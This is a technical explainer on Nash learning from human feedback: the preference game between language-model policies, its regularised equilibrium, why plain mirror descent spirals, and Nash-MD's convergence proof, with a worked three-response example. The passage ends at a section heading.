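# Mirror-descent and extragradient methods for finding Nash equilibria between language-model policies

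## The preference game and its equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The usual method converts those judgements into a score for each answer and trains the model to produce answers with higher scores. Instead of scoring answers, Nash learning sets up a game between two language models, in which each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. It looks for a model that no rival beats more than half the time, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The algorithms for finding this equilibrium differ considerably, but they all use the same game.

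A *prompt* is the text a user gives a language model, and a *response* y is the text the model returns. A *policy* π is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Models write a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y) is a product of token probabilities, but the theory treats the whole response as a single choice from a finite set. Most papers drop the prompt from their formulas because the game splits into a separate game for each prompt.

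The *preference function* P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. It satisfies P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so a response ties with itself at 1/2. A *preference model* is a network that predicts this number from both responses together. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, built theirs from a language model whose prompt asks which of two summaries is better, and then fine-tuned it on human comparisons. (A network obeys the sum-to-one rule only if somebody builds the rule in, for instance by averaging over the two orders of presentation. The theory takes it for granted.)

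One more quantity appears in nearly every formula. The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The *reference policy* π_ref is the fixed starting model that the trained policy should stay close to.

### Reward-model RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its standard form has two steps, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lay out in a recent tutorial. Step one fits a *reward model*, a network r that gives each response a single score. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model:

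P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This formula results if a person perceives each response's score with independent Gumbel noise added and picks the response with the larger noisy score. Training chooses the scores that make the recorded human choices most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

Step two trains the policy to maximise

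E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

where τ is the *regularisation strength*, the price of moving away from the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z

with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check it, write out the KL term and collect the logarithms. The objective becomes τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π̂). The first part does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only at π = π̂. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it is a sum over all possible texts, so in practice engineers move toward the optimum with policy-gradient methods. The formula still matters here, because the same calculation with a win rate in place of the score gives the equilibrium of the regularised game.

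The weak point is the Bradley-Terry assumption, which rules out cyclic preferences. If A beats B more than half the time, then r(A) > r(B). If B also beats C, then r(A) > r(C), so the model must predict that A beats C. But a population's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three raters, whose rankings from best to worst are C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of scores reproduces those majorities. Researchers disagree about how often real preference data contain cycles, and whether an equilibrium is the right goal when they do.

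### The game

Let two players choose policies π and π′. The first player's payoff is the win rate

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

and the second player's is P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π′). In the matrix notation of *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the payoff is πᵀPπ′, and the sum-to-one rule reads P + Pᵀ = 11ᵀ, the matrix of all ones. Whatever one player gains the other loses, and the two players face identical problems.

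The policy to look for is the one with the best worst case, that is, the π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′. Call this best worst case v. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the order of the two choices does not matter:

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′) = min_π′ max_π P(π ≻ π′)

The symmetry P(π ≻ π′) = 1 − P(π′ ≻ π) makes the right-hand side equal to 1 − v, so v = 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least 50% of comparisons against every rival, even if preferences are not transitive. Testing a policy against each individual response is enough to confirm that it has this property, because a rival that mixes responses gets the average of their win rates.

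Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* for systems that learn only from pairwise comparisons, such as a search engine that compares two rankings of results. They called the solution a *von Neumann winner*. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option, but there may be none when preferences form a cycle. A von Neumann winner always exists because choices can be randomised, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues also considered the Borda winner, the option with the best record against a uniformly random opponent, but objected that adding identical copies of an option can change which option wins. Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models and named the approach in a paper first circulated in December 2023.

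### A game with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. Each entry below is the probability that the response on the left wins.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

(This cycle is slightly stronger than consistent raters could generate between them. A fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities could add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. At least a tenth of the judgements have to come from people who are themselves going round in circles, or from a preference model with that habit.)

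Let the equilibrium give the responses probabilities a, b and c, all positive. Then each response must win exactly half the time against it. None can win more, or a rival would play that response alone and come out ahead. None can win less either, because the average of the three win rates, with weights a, b and c, is the policy's win rate against itself, which is 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from each win rate leaves three equations:

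- for A: 0.3b − 0.1c = 0
- for B: −0.3a + 0.2c = 0
- for C: 0.1a − 0.2b = 0

So a = 2b and c = 3b, and since the probabilities sum to one, the equilibrium is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). Against this mixture, A wins with probability 0.5/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.4/2 = 0.5, and so do B and C. Each response's probability is proportional to how lopsided the match between the other two is. C gets half the probability because A beats B by the widest margin and C beats A.

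Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model reproduces every response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the training pairs. If the pairs are drawn uniformly from the three responses, A's average is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.567, while B and C both average 0.467. The model must therefore give B and C equal scores and A a higher one. Matching the averages exactly requires a lead of log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 for A, so the model predicts that A beats B and C 60% of the time each. This is too low for B, which A beats 80% of the time, and picks the wrong winner for C, which beats A 60% of the time.

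A policy that maximises this score answers A every time and loses 60% of comparisons to a rival that always answers C. The KL penalty barely helps with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, since the closed-form optimum still puts 96.6% of its probability on A and loses to C 59.3% of the time.

The ranking also depends on where the comparisons came from. If 60% of the sampled responses are C and 20% each are A and B, the average win rates become 0.50 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.48 for C. The reward model now ranks B first, even though B loses to A four times out of five. Three copies of C in the menu would have the same effect, so this is the objection about copies in another form. Munos and colleagues show that whenever Bradley-Terry scores cannot express the preferences exactly, the fitted scores change with the sampling distribution. A preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′) pair by pair, so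 with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimates do not depend on how often each pair turned up. With finite data, they will still be worse on rare pairs.

### The regularised game

That last weakness is one reason to keep the KL penalty in the game. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is most trustworthy on responses like those the reference policy writes, and that one may in any case want to stay near a model already known to be safe. In the *regularised game* the first player's payoff is

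P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref)

Each player's payoff falls by τ times its own divergence from the reference policy, and the opponent's payoff rises by the same amount, so the sum of the payoffs stays constant.

The fixed-point equation follows in two moves. First hold the opponent π′ still. The term τ KL(π′‖π_ref) is out of the first player's hands, so that player maximises P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref). This is the second step of reward-model RLHF, except that the score of a response is now P(y ≻ π′), its win rate against the opponent. The closed form from before gives the best response:

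π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π′)/τ )

The second move is to note that at a symmetric equilibrium both players use the same policy, and each is a best response to the other. Setting π′ = π,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ )

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a policy that satisfies this equation as a best response to itself. The equation is not a closed-form solution, because π appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to iterate. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) write the same condition for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate parameter θ_y for every response and sets π(y) ∝ exp(θ_y). The condition is then θ = θ_ref + Pπ/τ, up to a constant. They also call its solution the quantal response equilibrium, an older term from economics.

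Under this equation, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero during training, and every other response keeps some probability. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of two responses' probabilities can change by a factor of at most e^(1/τ) relative to the reference. Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded, so the same value of τ has different effects in RLHF and in the game.

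Existence again comes from a minimax theorem, in a version that covers the curved KL terms. The regularised game also has only one equilibrium, which the original game cannot promise (two identical responses could split their probability in any ratio). Suppose that π and π′ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Taking logarithms,

τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = P(y ≻ π) + constant

and likewise for π′. Subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) − π′(y), and sum over y. The constants drop out because both policies sum to one. The left side is τ[ KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π) ]. The right side is

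P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π′) − P(π′ ≻ π) + P(π′ ≻ π′) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0

So both divergences are zero and the policies are equal. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a more general proof that does not assume symmetric play. When τ = 0, the identity reduces to 0 = 0, so it does not show that the policies are equal.

In the three-response game, take a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. The regularised equilibrium is then about (0.437, 0.196, 0.367). To verify it, compute the win rates against this policy:

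- A: 0.5 × 0.437 + 0.8 × 0.196 + 0.4 × 0.367 = 0.5221
- B: 0.2 × 0.437 + 0.5 × 0.196 + 0.7 × 0.367 = 0.4423
- C: 0.6 × 0.437 + 0.3 × 0.196 + 0.5 × 0.367 = 0.5045

Dividing by τ and exponentiating gives weights in the ratio 1 : 0.450 : 0.839. These normalise to (0.437, 0.197, 0.366), which matches our starting policy up to rounding.

The regularised equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.437, so it does not lie on the straight line between the uniform policy and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), which both give A one third. The pull toward uniform makes B more common and C less common than they would otherwise be, which favours A because A does well against B and badly against C.

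Regularisation also weakens the 50% guarantee, which now holds for P_τ but not for the plain win rate. In this example, the strongest opponent always answers A and wins 52.2% of comparisons. Lowering τ reduces this advantage. At τ = 0.01, the equilibrium is about (0.352, 0.161, 0.487) and the strongest opponent wins 50.3%. Some methods aim to remove the effect of τ altogether. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents one for games in which some equilibrium gives every response positive probability.

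### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

The *exploitability* of a policy is one half minus its win rate against its strongest opponent:

1/2 − min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the running example, the policy that always answers A has exploitability 0.1, the uniform policy has 0.067, and the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.1 has 0.022. Zhou and colleagues instead use the *duality gap*, max_π′ P(π′ ≻ π) − min_π″ P(π ≻ π″). By symmetry the first term is one minus the second, so the gap is twice the exploitability.

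Both measures have regularised versions, which use P_τ in place of P. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantees in terms of regularised exploitability. This is zero at the regularised equilibrium, although, as above, an opponent may still win more than half of plain comparisons against that policy. In a theorem showing that "the gap" goes to zero, the gap may be for either the regularised or the original game, so the definition is worth checking.

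An algorithm produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, and so on. *Last-iterate convergence* means that the newest policy approaches the equilibrium. *Average-iterate convergence* means only that the mixture of all the policies so far approaches it, while the newest one may keep circling it without getting closer. Much of the classical theory of learning in games guarantees average-iterate convergence, which is enough when a policy is a short list of probabilities.

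The average policy is close to useless for a language model. It picks one past model at random and answers with it, so using it requires storing every past model. A thousand updates to a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, leave 14 terabytes of weights. Computing the probability that the mixture gives to a response means running all thousand models on it. Zhou and colleagues call this prohibitive in both space and time. Averaging the weights into a single network takes much less storage and compute, but a network's output is not linear in its weights, and Munos and colleagues caution that the result need not match the average of the policies.

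Speed matters too, since every step requires new responses and new comparisons. Under *linear convergence*, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. An error that shrinks like 0.9^T after T steps falls to one thousandth within 66 steps, while an error that shrinks like 1/T takes 1,000 steps.

### Symbols in the papers

The algorithms also have a *step size* η, which sets how far one update moves the policy. Some use a *geometric mixture* of the policy π and the reference policy π_ref as the opponent. This mixture is the normalised product π(y)^(1−λ) π_ref(y)^λ, which amounts to a weighted average of log-probabilities. The *mixture weight* λ is the reference policy's share.

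Notation differs between papers. The most confusing symbol is β, which is the regularisation strength in the work on EGPO and Nash Prox and in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, but the mixture weight in the work on Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD. Munos and colleagues use μ for the reference policy, while Calandriello and colleagues use it for the policy that generated the data. Entries in the preference matrix of Dudík and colleagues range from −1 to +1, so an entry m corresponds to a win probability of (m + 1)/2.

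| Paper and algorithm | Reference policy π_ref | Regularisation strength τ | Step size η | Mixture weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues: Nash-MD (tabular) | μ | τ | η_t | η_t τ |
| Munos and colleagues: Nash-MD-PG (neural network) | μ | τ | optimiser's learning rate | β |
| Calandriello and colleagues: online IPO, IPO-MD | π^ref | τ | optimiser's learning rate | β (0 for online IPO) |
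| Zhou and colleagues: EGPO | π_ref | β | η | no separate symbol; ηβ weights the reference in each update |
| Tiapkin and colleagues: self-play policy gradient, the building block of Nash Prox | π^ref | β | γ_t | none |

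## Why plain mirror descent need not settle at the equilibrium

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is to let the model play against its own current version and shift probability toward the responses that win. Mirror descent is the standard form of this idea. An ordinary gradient step trades improvement in the payoff against the squared distance moved. Mirror descent makes the same trade with a different measure of distance, which for probability distributions is usually the KL divergence. With the current policy π_t as the opponent, the next policy is

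π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_t) ]

This is the second step of reward-model RLHF again, with the win rate against π_t as the score, π_t as the reference policy and 1/η as the price of moving. The closed form carries over:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

A response gains probability if it wins more often than average and loses probability otherwise. For a tabular policy, the step is θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηPπ_t. This rule is called *multiplicative weights*, or Hedge, in the older literature on games and online learning.

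### The policy spirals outward

Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate changes nothing, because the normalisation removes constants. So let m_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 and Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η m_t(y)), which gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η m_t(y) − log Z_t

Suppose some equilibrium π* gives every response positive probability. Averaging the equation over π* and rearranging,

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − η Σ_y π*(y) m_t(y)

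The last sum equals P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2. Every response wins exactly half the time against a full-support equilibrium, so π_t does too, and the sum is zero. Only log Z_t remains. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

log Z_t ≥ η Σ_y π_t(y) m_t(y) = η [ P(π_t ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] = 0

The divergence from the equilibrium therefore never falls. It stays constant only if all the m_t(y) are equal, in which case π_t is already an equilibrium.

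In the three-response game, A wins 56.7% of comparisons against the uniform policy, while B and C win 46.7% each. One mirror-descent step from the uniform policy with η = 1 therefore gives (0.356, 0.322, 0.322), and the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) rises from 0.0872 to 0.0883. The step moves A's probability away from its equilibrium value of 1/3 and lowers C's, even though C's equilibrium value is 1/2.

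Close to this equilibrium, the motion is almost a pure rotation. Linearising the update shows that each step turns the policy by about 0.1η radians and multiplies the divergence by about 1 + 0.01η². This factor is above 1 for any positive η, so smaller steps slow the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. At η = 1, one circuit takes about 63 steps and nearly doubles the divergence. At η = 0.1, a circuit takes about 630 steps and increases the divergence by 6 or 7%.

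The divergence grows without bound. If it stayed below some bound, every probability would stay above some positive value, and each step would add at least a fixed amount to the divergence, which would eventually exceed the bound. The lowest probability assigned to any response therefore approaches zero. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) cites earlier proofs of the same drift to the boundary in zero-sum games with fully mixed equilibria, and *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016) remarks that the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors may "repel" the update.

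Exploitability can fall even as the KL divergence rises. In the example, the first step lowers exploitability from 0.0667 to 0.0644. An inequality in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) bounds the duality gap by a multiple of the square root of the divergence, so a small divergence guarantees a small gap, but a large divergence does not imply a large gap. Still, exploitability is zero only at the equilibrium, so it stays positive for a policy that can never get closer to the equilibrium than where it started.

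The proof requires the equilibrium to have full support. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium plays only that response, and P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2 is positive until π_t plays only that response too. This term moves the policy toward the equilibrium, and with a small enough step it outweighs log Z_t. Plain mirror descent therefore works well on preferences like these, but it fails on the cyclic preferences that motivated the game.

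### The average still converges

The same equation gives a guarantee for the average of the policies. For any fixed rival π,

KL(π‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π‖π_t) = log Z_t − η [ P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ]

Add this up over T steps. The left side collapses to the last divergence minus the first, and the last is at least zero. On the right, the average over t of P(π ≻ π_t) is the rival's win rate against the average policy. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities confined to an interval, gives log Z_t ≤ η²/8. If D is the KL divergence of the strongest rival from the starting policy, then

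exploitability of the average ≤ D/(ηT) + η/8

The best fixed step size is η = √(8D/T), which makes the right side √(D/(2T)), so reaching exploitability ε takes at most D/(2ε²) steps. This is a bound on *regret*, which is what a player loses by not having used the best fixed policy from the start. In self-play, the average regret per step equals the exploitability of the average policy.

With three responses and a uniform start, D is at most log 3, so the bound for ε = 0.01 is about 5,500 steps. D can be much larger for a language model. If the strongest rival always gives one particular 200-token answer, and the starting model assigns that answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of 1/2, D is 139 and the bound is close to 700,000 steps.

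Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) base their algorithm SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) on a general version of this argument in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The usual method runs two learners against each other, but they prove that one is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of a learner that start from the same policy receive the same losses and so stay identical. The learner can be any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. For language models, SPO with Hedge gives exactly the update above, except that Swamy and colleagues scale payoffs from −1 to 1, so their η is half the one here. They also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T, when one option beats every other by a margin at least as large as any margin among the rest.

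Swamy and colleagues' practical version scores each new attempt by its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones and passes that score to a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At the end it returns the single policy that did best on validation data, which the theorem about the average does not cover. They tested it on control tasks, not on language models. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to end up somewhere on a plane, and each position lost to the positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads evenly over all directions. The agent kept moving around the circle during training and covered the directions only on average, as the theory predicts for a last iterate.

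Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the same multiplicative update and turn it into a regression that a large network can be trained on. Their method, SPPO, samples K responses per prompt from π_t, compares them with one another, and estimates each response's win rate. The next policy minimises

E_{y∼π_t} [ log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η( P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) ]²

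The exact update would also add log Z_t inside the bracket. Wu and colleagues leave it out because estimating it takes extra samples, and they justify the constant 1/2 by a case in which the two responses in each pair are equally likely to win. The omitted term is the same Jensen gap that causes the spiral. It is 0.0011 in the first step of the example and at most η²/8 in general. A loss on differences between two responses would cancel log Z_t exactly, but it can widen the gap between winner and loser without making the winner more likely. The SPPO loss instead gives each response its own target.

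Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks like 1/√T if the network can represent every update exactly and η also shrinks like 1/√T. They prove no such bound for the final model. Chen and colleagues therefore list SPPO among the methods with only average-iterate guarantees, and add that each of its steps requires a full inner optimisation.

### Adding the KL payment

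*RSPO* (2025) points out that SPPO also does nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model, so after several rounds the policy can write responses that the preference model misjudges. SPPO's preference model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters. The regularised game addresses both this drift and the spiral.

In the regularised game the gradient of the payoff includes the KL payment, so each response's win rate gives way to

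g_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 − τ log( π_t(y)/π_ref(y) )

Munos and colleagues show that mirror descent then becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) )

Each step shrinks the log-ratio between the policy and the reference by a factor of 1 − ητ and then adds the win rates. Any policy that the step leaves unchanged satisfies the fixed-point equation of the regularised game.

Repeating the earlier calculation with the regularised equilibrium π_τ* gives

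KL(π_τ*‖π_{t+1}) = (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) − η [ P_τ(π_τ* ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] + E_t

Here E_t is the Jensen gap for g_t, log Σ π_t exp(ηg_t) minus η Σ π_t g_t. The bracket is never negative, because no policy beats π_τ* in the regularised game. The outward push E_t is of order η² and the inward pull is of order η, so the pull is stronger when the step size η is small enough. Near the equilibrium g_t is almost constant, so E_t is close to zero.

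With τ = 0.1, η = 1 and a uniform reference policy in the three-response game, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls from 0.0495 to 0.0402 and then to 0.0327, and keeps shrinking by about 18% a step. At τ = 0.01, the same step size reduces the divergence by only about 1% a step near the equilibrium, and step sizes above about 2 make the policy move away from the equilibrium again. A weaker pull towards the reference policy brings the regularised equilibrium closer to the original one, but makes training slower and more sensitive to the step size.

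Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove last-iterate convergence for this update in a wider setting, where raters compare whole conversations. Their algorithm, MTPO, applies the update at each turn. In place of the immediate win rate it uses a *Q-function*: the expected win rate of the finished conversation after a given reply, minus the KL payments still to come. For conversations of H turns and step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), they show

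KL(π_τ*‖π_t) ≤ 32HQ² / ( τ²(t+1) ), with Q ≤ max{ 4τH log(1/π_min), 1 }

where π_min is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. The logarithm softens the dependence, but π_min can be astronomically small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some 200-token reply has probability at most 50,000^(−200), whose negative logarithm is about 2,160. At τ = 0.1 and H = 1, Q² can then be about 750,000.

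For a single turn, this factor seems to be an artifact of the proof. If training starts at π_ref, then log(π_t/π_ref) is, up to a constant, a weighted average of past win rates divided by τ. It varies by at most 1/τ across responses, and g_t varies by at most 2, so Hoeffding's lemma gives E_t ≤ η²/2 for any π_min. The same step sizes then give a bound of 2/(τ²(t+1)). With several turns, the Q-function also includes future KL penalties, so the argument does not carry over directly.

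In the neural version of MTPO, Shani and colleagues also depart from the theorem by dropping the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. They rely on the pull toward π_ref for stability, but expect that restoring the term would help.

### Preferences close to additive

A rate that depends only on τ and the number of steps does not reflect how cyclic the preferences are. Koriyama and Liang (2026) account for this in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They divide the preference margins by the regularisation strength, U = (P − 1/2)/τ, and measure how closely a sum of two terms, one for each response being compared, can approximate U. The smallest worst-case error, ‖U‖⊕, is zero if every margin is a difference of two scores. In that case the Nash equilibrium is the RLHF optimum for those scores.

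The three-response game has margins of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 around the cycle. The best scores leave an error of 0.2 on every pair, so ‖U‖⊕ = 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.1, ‖U‖⊕ is 2 and the largest entry of U is 3.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. The opponent plays its exact regularised best response to the current policy, and the policy then improves against that opponent, with an extra KL penalty, weighted by 1/s, for moving away from its current version. For any s up to 1/‖U‖⊕², the divergence from the equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + s in each round. In the example ‖U‖⊕ is 2, so s can be 1/4. The divergence then shrinks by at least 20% a round and reaches a thousandth of its starting value within 31 rounds. Koriyama and Liang say that earlier guarantees depended on the largest entry of U, which is 3 here. Using 3 in the same formula gives s = 1/9 and 66 rounds.

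If ‖U‖⊕ is below 1, alternating best responses converges, so the extra computation is unnecessary. In the example, this requires τ above 0.2. At τ = 0.1 the alternation does fail, because near the equilibrium each best response is about 6% further from it than the policy it responds to.

Choosing s is difficult because it requires knowing ‖U‖⊕, which nobody can compute exactly over the space of all texts. The largest imbalance around any three responses is between one and three times ‖U‖⊕, but finding the triple with the largest imbalance is hardly easier. ‖U‖⊕ also measures more than cycles, because the game uses probabilities, whereas the Bradley-Terry model adds log-odds. Three responses with Bradley-Terry scores 0, 2 and 4 have no cycle, yet their margins miss additivity by 0.28 around the triangle, compared with 0.6 in the cyclic example. Preferences are close to additive only when the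 score differences are small.

### Two repairs

Mirror descent spirals because each step responds to the opponent's current policy, but the opponent is the same model, so the step changes it too. One fix is to change the opponent, as Nash-MD does by playing against a mixture of the current policy and the reference. The other is to look ahead. EGPO and Nash Mirror Prox first compute a provisional next policy and then update using the win rates against it, while optimistic updates save computation by reusing win rates from the previous step. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, with η = 1 and no KL penalty, looking ahead makes the divergence shrink by 1% per step instead of growing by 1%.

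## Nash-MD: mirror descent against a mixture with the reference policy

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD in the same paper that first applied the preference game to language models. They changed only the opponent in regularised mirror descent, which let them prove that the newest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. The rate of convergence does not depend on the number of possible responses or on how unlikely they are under the reference policy.

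### One iteration

Each iteration begins by forming the geometric mixture of the current policy π_t and the reference policy, with λ = ητ as the reference's share:

q_t(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) / Z_t

Here Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one, and ητ can be at most 1. Next comes each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ q_t) = Σ_y′ q_t(y′) P(y ≻ y′). The iteration then ends with a mirror-descent step that starts from the mixture:

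π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ η P(π ≻ q_t) − KL(π‖q_t) ]

This has the usual closed form, π_{t+1}(y) ∝ q_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ q_t) ). In log-probabilities,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1−ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ q_t) + constant

Regularised mirror descent looks almost the same in this form. Its objective contains KL(π‖π_t) from the mirror step and ητ Σ_y π(y) log( π_t(y)/π_ref(y) ) from the game's KL payment. Added together, these equal KL(π‖q_t) up to a constant. Its update is therefore

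π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖q_t) ]

Both methods penalise distance from q_t, but only Nash-MD also uses q_t as the opponent.

The mixture needs two sets of weights, the current model's and the reference model's, which any trainer with a KL penalty already has loaded. Fictitious play, an older method for such games, needs far more storage because each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones.

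This example uses the three-response game with a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, so λ = 0.1. Training starts at the reference, so the current policy, the reference and their mixture are initially identical. The first step is therefore the same for both methods and moves the policy to (0.3559, 0.3220, 0.3220).

At the second step the mixture is (0.3536, 0.3232, 0.3232), a tenth of the way back to uniform in log-probability. The win rates of A, B and C are 0.5646, 0.4586 and 0.4707 against this mixture. Against the current policy they are 0.5644, 0.4576 and 0.4712. The next policies differ only in the fourth decimal place:

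| | A | B | C | KL from the regularised equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0495 |
| Step 1, both methods | 0.3559 | 0.3220 | 0.3220 | 0.0402 |
| Step 2, Nash-MD | 0.3768 | 0.3097 | 0.3135 | 0.0328 |
| Step 2, regularised mirror descent | 0.3768 | 0.3095 | 0.3137 | 0.0327 |

Nash-MD is very slightly behind after two steps. With a constant step size, it also settles slightly off the equilibrium, here at a divergence of about 0.0003, for reasons discussed under IPO-MD in the next section. The mixture adds little stability in this game. At τ = 0.01, regularised mirror descent stops settling once η exceeds about 2.0, compared with about 2.1 for Nash-MD. On this evidence, the main advantage of the mixture is that it makes the convergence proof short.

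### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues bounds the change in the divergence from the regularised equilibrium π_τ* at every step:

KL(π_τ*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tτ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) + 2η_t²

The step size η_t has a subscript because it can change during training. The first term on the right is the pull toward the equilibrium, and the second bounds how far one step can overshoot.

The proof starts with the distance from a policy to the mixture. Taking logarithms in the definition of q_t and averaging over any policy π gives

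KL(π‖q_t) = (1−ητ) KL(π‖π_t) + ητ KL(π‖π_ref) + log Z_t

To bound log Z_t, set π = q_t. The left side becomes zero, so log Z_t equals −(1−ητ) KL(q_t‖π_t) − ητ KL(q_t‖π_ref). Dropping the first of these terms, which is never positive, leaves log Z_t ≤ −ητ KL(q_t‖π_ref). (Munos and colleagues reach the same inequality through Jensen's.) With π = π_τ*, this yields

KL(π_τ*‖q_t) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) + ητ [ KL(π_τ*‖π_ref) − KL(q_t‖π_ref) ]

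This part relies on the game's penalty and the mirror step using the same divergence. Mixing log-probabilities then produces exactly the KL penalties in the regularised payoff.

Next comes the step from q_t to π_{t+1}. A standard lemma on mirror descent says that, for any π,

KL(π‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π‖q_t) + η Σ_y [ q_t(y) − π(y) ] P(y ≻ q_t) + 2η²

The payoff P(π ≻ π′) is linear in each policy separately, so the sum is exactly P(q_t ≻ q_t) − P(π ≻ q_t). The first term is 1/2 because any policy ties with itself.

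Now set π = π_τ* and combine the two inequalities. Apart from (1−ητ) KL(π_τ*‖π_t) and 2η², what remains on the right is

η [ 1/2 − P(π_τ* ≻ q_t) + τ KL(π_τ*‖π_ref) − τ KL(q_t‖π_ref) ]

This equals η[ 1/2 − P_τ(π_τ* ≻ q_t) ]. It is never positive, because π_τ* wins at least half the time against every policy in the regularised game, so dropping it proves the theorem.

The same proof does not work if the opponent is π_t. The sum in the second inequality then contains P(q_t ≻ π_t), which need not be 1/2, and the KL penalty is for q_t although the opponent is π_t. The terms no longer add up to the regularised payoff, and the difference needs a separate bound. Munos and colleagues attribute their result to the structure of the game, a bilinear payoff plus a KL penalty. They first prove it for a single prompt, but the inequality also holds for the average divergence over prompts because each prompt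 has its own independent game.

### From one step to a rate

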